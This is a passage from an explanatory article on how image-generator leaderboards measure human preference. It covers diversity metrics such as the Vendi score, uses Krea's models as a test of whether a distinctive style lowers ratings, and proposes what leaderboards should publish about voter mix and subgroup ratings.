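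If each person asks for four images, about 94% will get at least one panda of the kind they prefer with V (1 − 0.5⁴), compared with only 60% with S. V is therefore the better tool for this crowd despite its lower rating, but votes on single pairs can't show this because nobody sees what a second attempt would look like. Artificial Analysis makes only one image per prompt for each model, always with the same random seed.

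To measure variety, a tester has to make many images from the same prompt with different seeds. The tester then converts the images into lists of numbers with a network such as CLIP and calculates how similar the lists are. The simplest summary is the average distance between two images. Another is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of image there are:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i × ln λ_i)

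The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the images are spread over different kinds. Eight identical panda images score 1, eight completely different ones score 8, and four copies each of two unrelated images score 2. S would therefore score about 1 and V about 2, if the network treats the two kinds of panda as unrelated.

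The tester should check that the network's distances match differences people can see, because a network that mainly recognises objects might measure almost no distance between a moody panda and a bright one. Variety that comes from mistakes is also worthless. A generator that sometimes adds a third arm would score higher than one that doesn't, so people should remove faulty images before scoring variety.

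A tester can also measure how much one property varies. Mannering and colleagues did this for attractiveness while training two generators on preference scores. Faces became more attractive on average, and their attractiveness varied less, partly because many were already close to the top of the scale.

None of these measures shows whether the variety is useful. A leaderboard could test this by showing voters four images from each generator and asking which set contains the picture they would most like to keep. S would lose its advantage, because many people who like flasks would find a panda they want in V's set.

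### Krea's distinctive models

Models with a deliberate style should do badly if voters always reward the most conventional look. Krea's models are a useful test of this because the company trained FLUX.1 Krea towards its own taste and designed Krea 2 to cover many styles.

In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Krea 2 Large 24th of 165 models with 1,026 points, ahead of FLUX.2 [max]. That is a good result, although the leading model scored 169 points higher and should win about 73% of votes against Krea 2 Large. Krea 2 Turbo was eighth of 18 open models in Arena's August ranking, which Mannering and colleagues reproduce.

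FLUX.1 Krea is the more direct test of a single chosen taste. It had 844 points, compared with 841 for FLUX.1 [dev], so Krea's taste made practically no difference to the model's overall popularity with Artificial Analysis' evaluators. Some evaluators could still have loved Krea's style while others disliked it, which would count as a success for a company that set out to please people with a particular taste.

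These rankings are therefore evidence against the strong claim that a distinctive style always lowers a model's rating in human votes. They don't show how far a developer can depart from popular taste before the rating falls. They also can't separate style from technical quality, since a model that renders anatomy and lettering very well can win votes from people who would have preferred a different style.

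### What a leaderboard should publish

Arena and Artificial Analysis could make their ratings much easier to interpret by publishing five things alongside them:

- The mix of voters, including country, age band and experience with image tools, and the share of votes that the most active 10% of voters cast.
- Each model's rating within every group that has enough votes. With 1,000 votes on two evenly matched models, the margin is about 22 points, which is wide but enough to reveal large differences.
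- The share of votes that each type of prompt and each language receives, and the reasons for removing prompts.
- The exact question, with any hints that voters see.
- How much each model's rank changes when the operator gives the groups different weights.

The operator could make demographic questions optional, and could combine small groups to protect voters' privacy. Since demographics predict taste only weakly, the operator could also group voters by their choices on a shared set of images.

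For the last item, the operator would calculate ratings separately for each group, combine them in many proportions and record each model's highest and lowest rank. Artificial Analysis already publishes a range of ranks, such as 20th to 30th for Krea 2 Large, but that range accounts only for chance variation. The highest and lowest ranks recorded here would show how much a model's rank depends on the mix of voters.

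For X and Y, the operator could vary group 1's share of the votes from 60% to 90%. X would lead by 56 to 123 points across that range. The operator should also state that Y would overtake X if group 1 cast less than a third of the votes. A company whose customers mostly resemble group 2 would then know to choose Y, despite its lower rank.
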